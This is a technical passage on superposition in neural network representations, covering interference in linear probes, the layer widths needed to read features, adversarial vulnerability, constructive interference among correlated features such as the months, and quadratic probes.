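Real layers are likely to have many more features. Suppose a layer has d = 512 dimensions and stores m = 100,000 features in random directions of length 1. On each input, k = 20 of these features are active, each with a value of 1. One way to draw a random direction is to set each coordinate to 1/√d or −1/√d by tossing a coin. The inner product of two such directions is a sum of d terms, each equal to 1/d or −1/d. It has mean 0 and variance d · (1/d²) = 1/d, so two directions typically overlap by about 1/√d, or 0.044.

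A reading along one feature's direction picks up one such overlap from each other active feature. The signs are random, so the contributions partly cancel, while their variances add up to k/d. The interference then has a standard deviation of

√(k/d) = √(20/512) ≈ 0.2,

compared with a signal of 1.

This is a minor problem for a researcher interested in a single feature. With a threshold of 0.5, the interference causes an error only if it exceeds about 2.5 standard deviations in the wrong direction. If the interference is roughly Gaussian, this happens on 0.57% of inputs. On a test set where half the inputs have the feature, the probe has an accuracy of 99.4%, an AUC above 0.999 and an R² of 0.86.

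The same error rate is a serious problem for someone who checks all 100,000 features on one input. Of the 99,980 inactive features, 0.57% exceed the threshold, which gives about 570 false positives alongside the 20 active features. Probes that each look nearly perfect on a balanced test set can therefore produce a list of active features that is mostly wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.84 reduces the false positives to about one per input, but the probes then miss about four of the 20 active features.

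R² on natural inputs is worse still. If all features are equally common, each is active on only one input in 5,000, so its variance is 0.0002, and the interference has a variance about 200 times as large. The best linear decoder then has an R² of about 0.005, although its probe vectors are much the same as those that scored 0.86 on balanced data. Better probe vectors would hardly help, because the table of responses of m probes to m features, BᵀA, has rank at most d, while perfect recovery would require the identity matrix, which has rank m. Shi and colleagues derive from this that linear decoders leave at least (m − d)/m of the total variance unexplained when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The average R² is therefore at most d/m, which is 0.5 for the opposite pair and 0.005 here.

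### How wide a layer has to be

A wider layer has less interference, and several mathematical results establish how wide is enough. The results differ in the kind of decoder they allow and the inputs they cover.

If the decoder can be nonlinear, a width of about k log(m/k) is sufficient. Garg and colleagues start from this result, which comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder, called basis pursuit, finds the list of feature values z with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies Az = f. For a suitable matrix A, which a random draw usually provides, this recovers the true values exactly for every input with at most k active features, as long as there is no noise. In the example, k ln(m/k) is about 170, and the sufficient width is this number times a constant that the theorem does not specify. Such a small width is plausible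 because specifying which 20 of 100,000 features are active takes about 270 bits, and 512 numbers can hold far more than that at any reasonable precision.

Basis pursuit succeeds because it estimates all the features jointly. Once its solution includes a feature, it has accounted for that feature's contribution to every other reading. A linear probe computes a single weighted sum, which doesn't identify the other features that contributed to it.

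For a linear readout that has to work on every input with at most k active features, Garg and colleagues prove that a width proportional to k² log m is enough and that a width proportional to (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary. The sufficient width comes from a cautious argument about random directions. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, then k active features together contribute less than ε to any reading. For a given pair, the chance that the overlap exceeds a limit μ is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs, so all of them stay below the limit with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

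d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m − ln δ), with μ = ε/k.

The proof of the necessary width has to cover every possible choice of representation and probe vectors, including the nearly parallel ones of Proposition 9. It again uses the response table BᵀA, whose diagonal entries must all be close to 1. By a theorem of Noga Alon, the off-diagonal entries of such a table can all be small only if its rank is large. If d is too small, any group of about m/4k features must include a pair in which one feature's probe responds to the other feature by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, implies that there are then many such pairs, so at least one probe responds this strongly to 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign. When exactly those k features are active, the reading is off by more than ε, so the readout fails.

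This proof relies on one very unlucky input. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks instead what happens for a fixed set of active features when the directions are random. The interference is then a sum of k terms with random signs, and the chance that it exceeds ε in a given reading is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2k). Adding this up over m readings gives the condition

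d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

This width grows with k, whereas the width needed for the uniform guarantee grows with k². The formula does not allow for noise. Reserving half of the tolerance ε for noise would quadruple the required width.

To compare the two linear results, take m = 100,000 and k = 20 as before, with a tolerance of ε = 0.5 and a failure probability of δ = 0.01. For the uniform guarantee, μ is 0.025 and the width is 3,200 × 27.6, or about 88,400. For a fixed set of active features, the width is 160 × 16.8, or about 2,700.

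| Task of the readout | Sufficient width | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear recovery, every sparse input | about k log(m/k) | 170 times an unspecified constant |
| Linear readout, a fixed set of active features, with high probability | about k log m | 2,700 |
| Linear readout, every sparse input | about k² log m | 88,400 |

The 1% failure probability means different things in the two linear cases. In the uniform guarantee, it is the chance of drawing a bad set of random directions. If the set is good, the readout works on every input. In Vompa's result, each input has its own 1% chance of failure, so even a layer with typical directions may fail on about one input in a hundred. A width of 88,400 is also not much smaller than the 100,000 dimensions that would give every feature its own dimension.

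Both numbers are upper estimates. In the 2,700-dimensional layer, if the 20 features that overlap most with a given feature's direction were all active, they would typically contribute about 1.5 to its reading, three times the tolerance. A width of about 23,000 would reduce this to 0.5 for a typical feature, so the uniform formula overstates the required width, at least for random directions. For a fixed set of active features, a Gaussian approximation gives about 2,300 instead of 2,700. Vompa tested an approximation of this kind in simulations with 512 to 4,096 features and up to 24 active ones, running 40,000 trials for each setting. The approximation closely matched the observed failure rate when failures were rare.

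Much of the width in these linear results is needed to read all the features at once. For one feature chosen in advance, a width of about 530 keeps the interference below 0.5 on 99% of inputs, which is why single probes in the 512-dimensional example looked so accurate. Inactive features cause nearly all the errors in that example because there are so many of them. At the threshold of 0.5, the probes produce about 570 false positives per input but miss an active feature on only about one input in ten.

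### Why a ReLU helps on average but not in the worst case

The uniform lower bound still holds if the probe adds a constant and a ReLU. Garg and colleagues find that the necessary width also grows just as fast when features are either 0 or 1 and each probe has its own threshold. Neither a threshold nor a ReLU can reverse the order of two weighted sums, so neither can correct a probe that gives an input without the feature a higher sum than an input with it. This seems to contradict the result for the opposite pair, where a ReLU raised R² from 0.5 to nearly 1.

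R² for the opposite pair is an average over inputs, whereas the lower bound requires the decoder to succeed on every input with up to k active features. The ReLU decoder does well on average because it fails only when both features are active, which is rare. For k = 2, the requirement includes that input, and the ReLU decoder does not meet it because f is 0 when both features are active, just as it is when neither is.

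The same holds in the larger example with 512 dimensions, where the best linear decoder had an average R² of 0.005. Applying the threshold of 0.84 to the same readings, with each "yes" counted as 1 and each "no" as 0, raises the average R² to about 0.74 because it removes nearly all of the small interference on inactive features. But the worst set of 20 active features typically adds more than 3 to the reading of an inactive one, and neither this threshold nor a ReLU with a similar constant would prevent a false positive on that input. The lower bound restricts only how fast the width must grow, so a ReLU may still reduce the required width by a constant factor. For example, on inputs with at most one active feature, a ReLU recovers the values of two features with opposite directions exactly from a single dimension.

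A nonlinear probe therefore won't necessarily overcome interference. Basis pursuit finds all the active features jointly and requires knowing the matrix A. A small neural network trained to detect one feature gets only the activation vectors and that feature's labels, so it may not learn to identify and subtract the others. Garg and colleagues leave the analysis of two-layer decoders to future work. The information may still be present even if a linear probe and a small nonlinear one both fail. Vompa suggests that language models could hold features too densely for any linear readout, because other work has proved that their architecture can carry out iterative decoding. That proof does not show that trained models actually do this.

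If interference causes a probe's errors, their variance should grow in proportion to the number of other active features, and the probe should give high readings for an inactive feature mainly when features that overlap with it are active. Interference is a less likely cause if the probe fails as often on inputs with few active features as on inputs with many. In a trained network, however, the number of active features can only be estimated.

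### Adversarial examples as worst-case inputs

Adversarial examples provide some evidence that interference matters in trained networks. These are inputs with a small, deliberate change that makes a network go wrong, such as an altered photograph of a truck that looks the same to a person but that the network classifies as a car. Superposition may explain why they work. An attacker could slightly activate many features whose interference with a target feature has the same sign. Each contribution is negligible, but together they can exceed the signal. Natural inputs rarely combine features this way, so a network can work well on ordinary data and still be easy to fool.

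Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial changes in their inputs as superposition set in, but they hesitated to draw conclusions about real networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of this vulnerability. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varied how often the features were active, and attacked each network with changes one tenth the size of the average input. Vulnerability generally increased with the number of features per dimension. Conversely, adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, reduced the number of features per dimension.

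The one exception to the trend was that vulnerability dropped when the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis have no firm explanation, but they suspect that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the total amount. The worst-case argument is consistent with this. A feature in an opposite pair overlaps with only one other feature, so an attacker has few overlaps to combine.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real network is less direct, because they could not control how much superposition it had. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that had received different amounts of adversarial training. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they cannot think of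 another explanation. But adversarial training could make activations easier to reconstruct without changing the number of features. Shi and colleagues make a similar objection and cite Bereska and colleagues (2025), who found that a different estimate of the number of features sometimes increased as networks became more robust. Images altered by a strong attack also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder directions in ResNet18's last stage as clean images did. This fits the interference account, although unusual images might activate more directions for other reasons.

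Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make a more precise prediction. In their synthetic task, a linear network with a narrow middle layer has to decide which of several classes has the most evidence in the input. The activation vector is f = Ax, where x is the input, and the score of class i is wᵢ · f. The attack of a given size that most favors class t over class s is then proportional to

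Aᵀ(wₜ − wₛ).

In the trained networks, each class's columns of A point roughly along that class's own vector w. The attack predicted by the formula therefore changes the evidence for a third class in proportion to the overlap between that class's vector and wₜ − wₛ. Attacks found by a standard search method that did not use the formula had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted direction.

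Two controls link these attacks to overlap. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When Stevinson and colleagues kept one class orthogonal to the rest during training, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs. The experiments also suggest why an attack designed for one network often works on another. With independent inputs, each network arranged its directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. With a strong pattern of correlations between inputs, all networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

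Stevinson and colleagues also tested image classifiers called vision transformers on real images, adding a narrow layer just before the output. They measured how much each successful attack changed the scores of classes other than its source and target, and correlated these changes with the overlaps between the output vectors. On a dataset with ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional narrow layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. On a dataset with a hundred classes, it fell from 0.61 at 20 dimensions to 0.34 at 100.

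Some of this correlation comes from the design. If ten scores all depend on two numbers, an attack that raises one score relative to another will almost always change the rest. The measurements show that overlap shapes the attacks in a very narrow layer, but not that a network without overlap would be harder to fool. Shi and colleagues note that the robustness of these classifiers to attack was low at every width of the narrow layer and changed little. In the synthetic task, by contrast, removing the overlap removed the attacks. Something other than interference between the output classes must therefore be making the wider classifiers vulnerable.

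The pattern can also appear without a built-in narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained classifiers with 384 dimensions and ten classes under increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As the penalty grew, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Interference therefore depends on how many dimensions a network uses, which can be far fewer than the layer has. But the correlation was weak under the mildest penalty, and they claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability, not necessary.

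## Correlated features whose overlap helps the readout

The estimates for random directions treated interference as noise. That is reasonable when features are active independently of each other, but in text they rarely are. For example, a passage that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December. If the directions for the two words overlap, "December" raises the reading of "Christmas" mainly in passages that also mention Christmas. Prieto and colleagues use the term constructive interference for interference from correlated features that makes a reading more accurate. They use it to explain arrangements, such as a circle of months, that the toy models with opposite pairs and polytopes did not produce.

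### Two correlated features in one dimension

Suppose that two features share a single dimension, as in the earlier example, but now point the same way and have a correlation of ρ:

f = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

Each representation vector is the single number 1/√2, and reading feature 1 along it gives

(z₁ + z₂)/2 = z₁/2 + z₂/2.

The first half is signal and the second is interference. If both features have the same average and the same variance v, the error (z₂ − z₁)/2 has a variance of v(1 − ρ)/2, so

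R² = 1 − (1 − ρ)/2 = (1 + ρ)/2.

This is 0.5 for independent features, the same limit as for the opposite pair, and 0.95 at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 1 the two features always have the same value, so the interference adds exactly the half that is missing from the signal.

### Interference proportional to the signal

Prieto and colleagues extend this to m features in d dimensions. Their autoencoder computes f = Az and reconstructs feature i as

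ẑᵢ = σ(‖aᵢ‖² zᵢ + the sum over all other features j of (aᵢ · aⱼ) zⱼ + cᵢ),

where cᵢ is a constant and σ is a ReLU or, in a linear autoencoder, has no effect. The weights are "tied", which means that the same matrix A both writes and reads, so each feature's probe vector equals its representation vector. The term ‖aᵢ‖² zᵢ is the signal, and the sum is the interference.

The best linear autoencoder has a known form. Its matrix AᵀA projects the list of feature values onto their top d principal components, the d directions along which these lists vary most. (The values are measured from their averages here, and the constants handle the rest.) Now suppose that the covariance matrix of the features has a rank of at most d. All m features then vary along no more than d independent directions, and the projection leaves every list unchanged. Since ẑᵢ = zᵢ, the interference must be

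zᵢ − ‖aᵢ‖² zᵢ = (1 − ‖aᵢ‖²) zᵢ.

The interference is proportional to the feature's own value, however many other features are active. For the pair with ρ = 1, ‖aᵢ‖² is 1/2 and the interference is zᵢ/2.

The feature covariance in real text is only approximately low-rank. Variance outside the top d components causes errors in the readings, including false positives for inactive features. A ReLU with a negative constant can remove many of these, so both mechanisms can operate in one network.

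The earlier limit of d/m on the average R² of linear decoders assumes uncorrelated features, so it does not apply here. Such a layer recovers more than d features only because some are predictable from others, and it still holds at most d independent quantities. This is closer to ordinary data compression than to the extra storage that the word "superposition" suggests.

### Why weight decay and a narrow layer favour this solution

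Weight decay penalizes the sum of all squared weights, which for this autoencoder is the sum of ‖aᵢ‖² over all features. If each feature is to be read from its own signal while a ReLU removes the interference, ‖aᵢ‖² has to be about 1 for every stored feature, and the sum is about m. For the projection, the sum is the trace of AᵀA, which is exactly d. (Prieto and colleagues use the two letters the other way round, so in their notation the low-rank solution has a squared norm of m instead of d.)

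With 10,000 features and 800 dimensions, the penalty is therefore based on 800 instead of 10,000, and a narrower layer reduces it further. The low norm also weakens the signal. The average ‖aᵢ‖² is 800/10,000, or 0.08, so other features have to supply the remaining 0.92 of a typical reading.

Prieto and colleagues observed the change from one solution to the other in a small experiment. They generated data with 12 features arranged in a cycle, so that neighbours tended to be active together, and trained autoencoders of different widths on it. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder learned the same circle as the linear one. Between six and ten dimensions, it arranged the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with 12 it gave each feature a direction at right angles to the rest.

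They define two categories for such cases. A feature in superposition is in *linear superposition* if some linear decoder recovers it with an R² above a chosen threshold. It is in *nonlinear superposition* if some decoder reaches the threshold but no linear decoder does. With a threshold of 0.9, the pair with ρ = 0.9 is in linear superposition. The opposite pair with p = 0.05 is in nonlinear superposition, because its R² was 0.5 for a linear decoder and 0.95 for a ReLU. R² is an average over a dataset, so the same feature in the same network can change category when the data change.

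### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

To test the idea on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues built a dataset with known features from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words after removing common function words. Each sample is a vector of 10,000 zeros and ones that records which of these words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They used about 1.6 million samples for training and 180,000 for validation. The autoencoder has a ReLU and the same design as the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. It computes f = Az, so every word is linearly represented by construction, and the only question is whether the words are also linearly accessible.

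With 200 dimensions, the directions of related words, such as verbs, personal names and sports, formed clusters. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions and reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, as the argument about weight norms predicts.

In the data, January occurs with February and December more often than with August, and the first two principal components of the twelve month features trace a circle in calendar order. The months' representation vectors in a 1,000-dimensional autoencoder also form a circle in this order. A linear decoder fitted to the activations recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, and no two months' vectors were orthogonal, so they meet the definition of linear superposition.

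The 0.98 figure is weaker evidence for constructive interference than it may appear. Almost any two trained vectors have a nonzero inner product, and a newly fitted decoder can cancel overlap, as the probe vector b₁ did, as well as exploit it. Two coordinates also cannot hold twelve yes-or-no values so accurately unless the months nearly determine one another. The circle must be only the most visible part of an arrangement that uses more dimensions, and the third principal component does show a wave on top of the circle. In wider autoencoders, the months became nearly orthogonal and lost their ordered arrangement, while the first ten Roman numerals kept theirs longer.

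When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the autoencoder reconstructs it at 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" and "Day" raise this value, and in 81% of the validation samples that contain "Christmas", the other words bring the value closer to 1. If all twelve months occur together, their contributions nearly cancel, so a list of months does not produce a false "Christmas".

"Beatles" depends on its context even more. The word and the band members' surnames each have a validation R² above 0.5, but an R² near zero when they appear alone. Context improves the reconstruction in 81% of the samples that contain "Beatles", the same share as for "Christmas". For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, it helps in every sample. The negative constant keeps the reading at zero when the related words occur without the target. It also lowers the reading when the target appears among words it rarely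 occurs with, but training still produces a negative constant because such samples are rare.

Prieto and colleagues then used a threshold of 0.5 to classify the words of an 800-dimensional autoencoder. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in nonlinear superposition. They do not say how the remaining 5,405 words were classified, or whether this autoencoder had weight decay. Under their definitions, a word is not in superposition if no decoder recovers it to the threshold, so the autoencoder probably reconstructed most of these words too poorly to meet it.

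According to an appendix, poorly reconstructed words with an R² below 0.3 still lie in meaningful clusters, because the autoencoder places them along directions they share with related words. A feature's sensible position among related features therefore does not prove that a layer stores the feature itself.

The split also separates two ideas that Prieto and colleagues call by one name. They describe linear superposition as the regime in which constructive interference operates, but the 522 words that meet the formal definition are the most frequent ones, which tend to get the most space and whose readout tends to depend least on the words that occur with them. "Beatles", whose readout depends most on such words, is probably too rare to be in this group. A high linear R² and a large contribution from context are separate findings, so a researcher has to measure both.

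As samples got longer, fewer principal components accounted for 95% of the variance, and a linear probe reproduced a larger share of the autoencoder's output. Longer samples contain more active words, which would add interference if the features were independent. The number of active features alone therefore does not determine how well a linear probe works.

### A probe that depends on companion words

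Constructive interference can make a linear probe look better than it is. If each feature in the pair with ρ = 0.9 is present in half of the inputs, exactly one of the two is present in 5% of inputs. Over all inputs, the reading (z₁ + z₂)/2 has an R² of 0.95 and an AUC of 0.999. On a test set containing only that 5%, every reading is 0.5 and the AUC falls to chance. No other probe, linear or nonlinear, can do better on that set, because the activation vector is the same whichever feature is present.

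In less extreme cases, such as "Christmas", the layer holds some signal for the word itself. A probe that compares the autoencoder's reading with a threshold of 0.5 will usually detect the word in a passage about winter holidays and miss it when it stands alone. Two researchers using the same probe vector on different test texts could disagree about whether the layer represents "Christmas" linearly.

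A probe may fail when a feature appears in unusual combinations with other features for two reasons. The layer may hold only a weak signal for the feature, or it may hold a strong one that the probe underuses because correlated features predicted the feature well enough in the training data. The corrected probe vector in the section on overlapping directions is an example of the second cause, since it kept part of the interference from a correlated feature. Refitting the probe on inputs where the feature and its usual companions vary independently helps distinguish these causes. If the new probe works, the layer held a usable signal and the old probe underused it. If a linear and a nonlinear probe both fail after refitting, a weak signal is more likely.

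### What the bag-of-words setting leaves out

The most obvious simplification is tying the weights, since a language model uses different weights to write a feature and to read it. The argument about weight norms still holds with separate weights. For any two vectors, ‖aᵢ‖² + ‖bᵢ‖² is at least 2(aᵢ · bᵢ), so giving each of m features a signal of 1 requires a total squared norm of at least 2m, while the projection still needs only 2d. But without weight decay, a linear autoencoder with separate weights could stretch its activations in any direction and correct for it when reading, so the months' representation vectors would not have to form a circle.

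A second simplification is that the features are known. Prieto and colleagues could switch on "Christmas" alone because each input was a list of words. In a language model, a researcher has to guess which features exist and cannot activate one without also activating others. The autoencoder also only has to reproduce its input, whereas a language model computes with its features. Prieto and colleagues trained a more realistic model, a two-layer transformer, which is the architecture of current language models, and found the same clusters and circle of months. But its task was to report which words had occurred so far, which again rewards storing words. They acknowledge that they have no complete mathematical account of when a network will exploit interference and when it will filter it out.

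### The circle of months in language models

Circles and clusters in language models had been a puzzle before this work. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* presents the circle of weekdays as structure that superposition does not explain and that is probably important for the model's computation. The autoencoders provide a simpler explanation for some of these cases, since compressing correlated yes-or-no features is enough to produce a circle. (Other circles arise without correlated data and depend on which variable the network represents.)

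*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle mathematically for word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. Their training depends only on a table that compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would by chance. For two months, the table entry depends only on how many months apart they are. Any table with this symmetry has sine and cosine waves as its eigenvectors, and the embeddings reproduce the leading ones. The slowest pair of waves puts the months on a circle, and faster waves add ripples. The predicted shape closely matched both the activations of a large language model and embeddings trained on Wikipedia.

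They then deleted all 144 entries for pairs of months from a table of 25,000 words. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the correct order (leaving out "May"). The information came from other seasonal words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse holds for "beach". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

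This makes companion features harder to control for. A researcher who builds a test set for "December" by removing the other months would leave in many words that also indicate the season. However, the deletion experiment used only word embeddings, and it concerns the positions of word vectors, not how accurately a feature can be read from a passage in which many features are active. Separately, the predicted shape matches a large language model's activations. This shows that such a model can have the kind of geometry that constructive interference produces, but not how much its later layers depend on that geometry.

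### Predicting errors on combined concepts

Overlap can also do harm in language models. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to use it to predict which combinations of concepts a model will get wrong, without running the model on any of them. They first estimate a vector for each single concept. Then, for each concept in a combination, they average the absolute cosines between its vector and those of the other concepts. The highest of these averages is the combination's score. With two concepts, the score depends only on the absolute cosine between their vectors.

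They first tested small transformers on SCAN, where the model translates artificial commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. The models had 8 to 64 dimensions and were trained on between 4% and 80% of the possible commands. Higher scores generally went with more errors, though the correlation for individual commands was never stronger than −0.28. It was slightly positive in three models, all of which translated more than 99% of the commands correctly.

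The next test used the language model Llama-3.2-3B on questions that combine two facts, such as the birth year of the person who wrote *1984*. Lu and colleagues kept only questions for which the model could answer correctly about each fact separately. When they grouped the questions into bins by score, the correlation between score and accuracy was −0.855. For individual questions it was only −0.21, so the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether an answer was right. The score is therefore useful for collecting a set of difficult questions, but it predicts poorly whether the model will answer a particular question correctly.

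The result also depends on subtracting a group average, such as the average for questions of the same type, from each activation vector before computing cosines. Without this step, the correlation for individual questions was +0.18, opposite in sign to the prediction. The step is reasonable because a component that a whole group shares can dominate the cosines, and the predicted pattern also appeared within groups without it. But Lu and colleagues identified the groups by inspecting plots, and anyone applying the method to another model would have to make a similar judgement.

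In a third test, the same model had to recall facts in ten languages other than English. The score compared a fact's vector, taken from the English question, with a set of directions typical of the target language. The metric was PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. For a random ranking, it equals the share of wrong answers.

| Language | PR-AUC of the score | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
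| Dutch | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Spanish | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Chinese | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Korean | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The score beat a random ranking in all ten languages, though often only slightly. Lu and colleagues also predicted accuracy for whole categories of facts, such as national capitals. They report strong correlations for most languages, but the correlations in their table range from −0.06 for Vietnamese to −0.66 for Japanese, and only four of the eleven, counting English, are statistically significant at the 5% level.

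Lu and colleagues suggest that the errors occur because later layers read features with slightly wrong probe vectors. If a probe vector is off by a vector of length η, the reading changes by at most η times the length of the activation vector, which is longer when the active features point in similar directions. This effect is modest for two features, since two vectors of length 1 add up to a length of 1.41 at right angles and 1.73 at a cosine of 0.5. By this argument, a negative cosine should reduce errors, but the score does not depend on the cosine's sign.

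Another explanation is that when training data rarely combine two concepts in varied ways, the model learns vectors for them that are close together and also doesn't learn to combine them well. The SCAN models trained on fewer commands did have less clearly separated concept vectors. Lu and colleagues did not test whether changing the angles between vectors changed the errors, so their results don't show that overlap causes the mistakes.

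They consider only harmful interference and leave constructive interference to future work. Both sets of results could hold if overlap helps with concepts that usually occur together and hurts with concepts that vary independently. One could test this by sorting the same questions by how often their concepts occur together in the training text. If so, the link between high cosines and errors should be weaker, or even reversed, for the pairs that occur together most often.

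## Two features stored on one axis

Correlated features can share directions because each helps to predict the other. Independent features can also share an axis if the network reads them in different ways. If two features point in opposite directions, so that f = z₁ − z₂, the sign of f shows which one is active, but this fails when both are active. Both can be read at once if one feature instead sets the sign of f and the other sets its magnitude. A linear probe can then read the first feature perfectly, while least squares finds no linear relationship between f and the second.

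### Four points on a line

Suppose that the position x along one axis takes four values, all equally common.

| x | Food | Country | x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | no | no | 9 |
| −1 | no | yes | 1 |
| +1 | yes | yes | 1 |
| +3 | yes | no | 9 |

A text mentions a food if x is positive, and a country if x is close to zero. Each combination of the two features occurs in a quarter of the texts, so neither feature helps to predict the other.

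A threshold at zero reads "food" without error. For "country", let z be 1 for texts that mention one and 0 for the rest. Then

Cov(x, z) = E[xz] − E[x]E[z] = (−1 + 1)/4 − 0 = 0.

The least-squares slope is this covariance divided by the variance of x, which is 5, so the slope is zero too. The fitted probe predicts 1/2 for every text and has an R² of 0. But x² is 1 for every text with a country and 9 for every text without one, so a threshold of 5 on x² separates the classes perfectly.

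The covariance is zero because two exact relationships cancel. Among the texts with a food, x is 1 with a country and 3 without, so the line ẑ = (3 − x)/2 predicts "country" exactly. Among the texts without a food, the same line gives 2 with a country (x = −1) and 3 without (x = −3), so the AUC is 0. A researcher who collected only texts about food would therefore report a perfect linear probe for "country", although it ranks all other texts in reverse.

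A product gives the same reading as the distance from zero. Let s be +1 for texts with a food and −1 for texts without. Then s · x = |x|, which is 1 with a country and 3 without. If c is likewise +1 with a country and −1 without, the position itself is

x = 2s − sc.

The product sc is +1 when a text has both features or neither and −1 when it has exactly one, so it is an exclusive-or with the sign reversed. The axis therefore represents "food" and "food and country match" linearly, but not "country". Adding a country to a text moves x by +2 if the text has no food and by −2 if it does, so no single representation vector describes "country". Whether the code counts as linear depends on the choice of variable, as it does for disc colour and the player to move in Othello.

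### What equal averages rule out

In the example, the average position is 0 both with and without a country. If a linear probe separated two classes perfectly, one class's readings would all lie above a threshold and the other's all below it, so their averages would differ. Equal class averages therefore rule out perfect linear separation in any number of dimensions. They also make every least-squares weight zero, because the covariance between the activations and a yes-or-no feature is proportional to the difference between the class averages.

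*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves more generally that if the class averages are equal, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess on any loss that is convex in the prediction. By Jensen's inequality, a probe's average loss over a class is at least the loss at its average reading for that class. The average reading is the same for every class, so giving that reading for every input does at least as well as the probe. Logistic regression minimizes a convex loss, so it too cannot detect "country" in the four-point example.

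Accuracy is not a convex loss, and a threshold can still beat chance. The rule "country if x is above −2" is right at −3, −1 and +1 and wrong only at +3, for an accuracy of 0.75. The AUC of x is 0.5 here, but only because the four positions are symmetric. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the AUC of a linear score can differ from 0.5 even when the class averages are equal. For example, suppose all texts with a country lie at 0, while two thirds of the others lie at −1 and one third at +2. Both classes average 0, but the AUC of x is 2/3.

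In a finite sample, the averages also differ slightly by chance. A linear probe fits this difference, which may have the opposite sign in the test data, so the probe can score somewhat below 0.5 on a feature with this kind of code.

### Quadratic probes and their eigenvalues

A quadratic probe adds squares and products of the activations to a linear one. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, write its score as

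fᵀWf + w · f + b,

where W is a symmetric matrix with one weight for each pair of activations. Setting W to zero gives back the linear probe. If the two classes are Gaussian with covariances Σ₊ and Σ₋, the best choice is

W = −½(Σ₊⁻¹ − Σ₋⁻¹).

The quadratic term vanishes when the covariances are equal, so a quadratic probe helps when the classes differ in spread as well as in average. In the four-point example, x has a variance of 1 for the points with a country and 9 for the points without one. The formula gives W = −4/9 and a score of ln 3 − (4/9)x², which is 0.65 at ±1 and −2.9 at ±3. This score classifies all four points correctly, although they are far from Gaussian.

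The linear term is needed to place the centre. If every position in the example increases by 10, the positions become 7, 9, 11 and 13, and their squares no longer separate the classes. The square of x − 10 still separates them, and it equals x² − 20x + 100.

To see what shape a fitted probe has found, a researcher can split W into its eigenvectors qᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ:

fᵀWf = the sum over i of λᵢ(qᵢ · f)².

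Each term is the square of an ordinary linear reading. A negative eigenvalue lowers the score as an input moves away from the centre along its axis. The boundary between the classes is an ellipsoid if all the eigenvalues have the same sign and saddle-shaped if the signs are mixed. One eigenvalue much larger than the rest suggests that the probe relies mostly on a single axis. Relative size is less reliable evidence than sign, because rescaling the activations can change the eigenvalues' relative sizes but not how many are positive or negative. Scoring the leading axis on its own is a better check.

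There is a mathematical reason to choose quadratic probes over other nonlinear ones. Cosines are hard to interpret because the choice of coordinates is free, and in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) use the same freedom to restrict which probes to consider. They require a family of probes to stay the same under every invertible change of coordinates, including shifts. They prove that a family with finitely many adjustable weights, combined linearly, must then consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the family of degree 1, and quadratic probes are the family of degree 2. In one test, they placed two independent signs in a 64-dimensional space and used probes to predict whether the signs were equal. A linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501, and a quadratic probe had 1.000. Other tasks they constructed need a degree of up to eight, with every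 lower degree at chance, so a failed quadratic probe does not prove that a feature is absent.

For a layer of 4,096 numbers, a quadratic probe's weight matrix W has almost 17 million entries, so Zhu and Khalili restrict it to a low rank. At rank one, the quadratic part is the product of two linear readings, (u · f)(v · f). This is a reading by size when u and v are equal and a reading by product when they differ.

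Lee and Kondor used such a product to test whether a subject and a verb agree in number in three Pythia language models. A linear combination of the two words' linear probe scores gave an AUC of 0.73 to 0.76, and a single product raised this to 0.90 to 0.96. A full quadratic probe on the same scores overfitted and reached only 0.82 to 0.87. But agreement is a product by definition, because it depends on whether two words have the same number, and Lee and Kondor even paired words from different sentences. The result shows that detecting agreement requires a product, but it doesn't show that the models store agreement as one.

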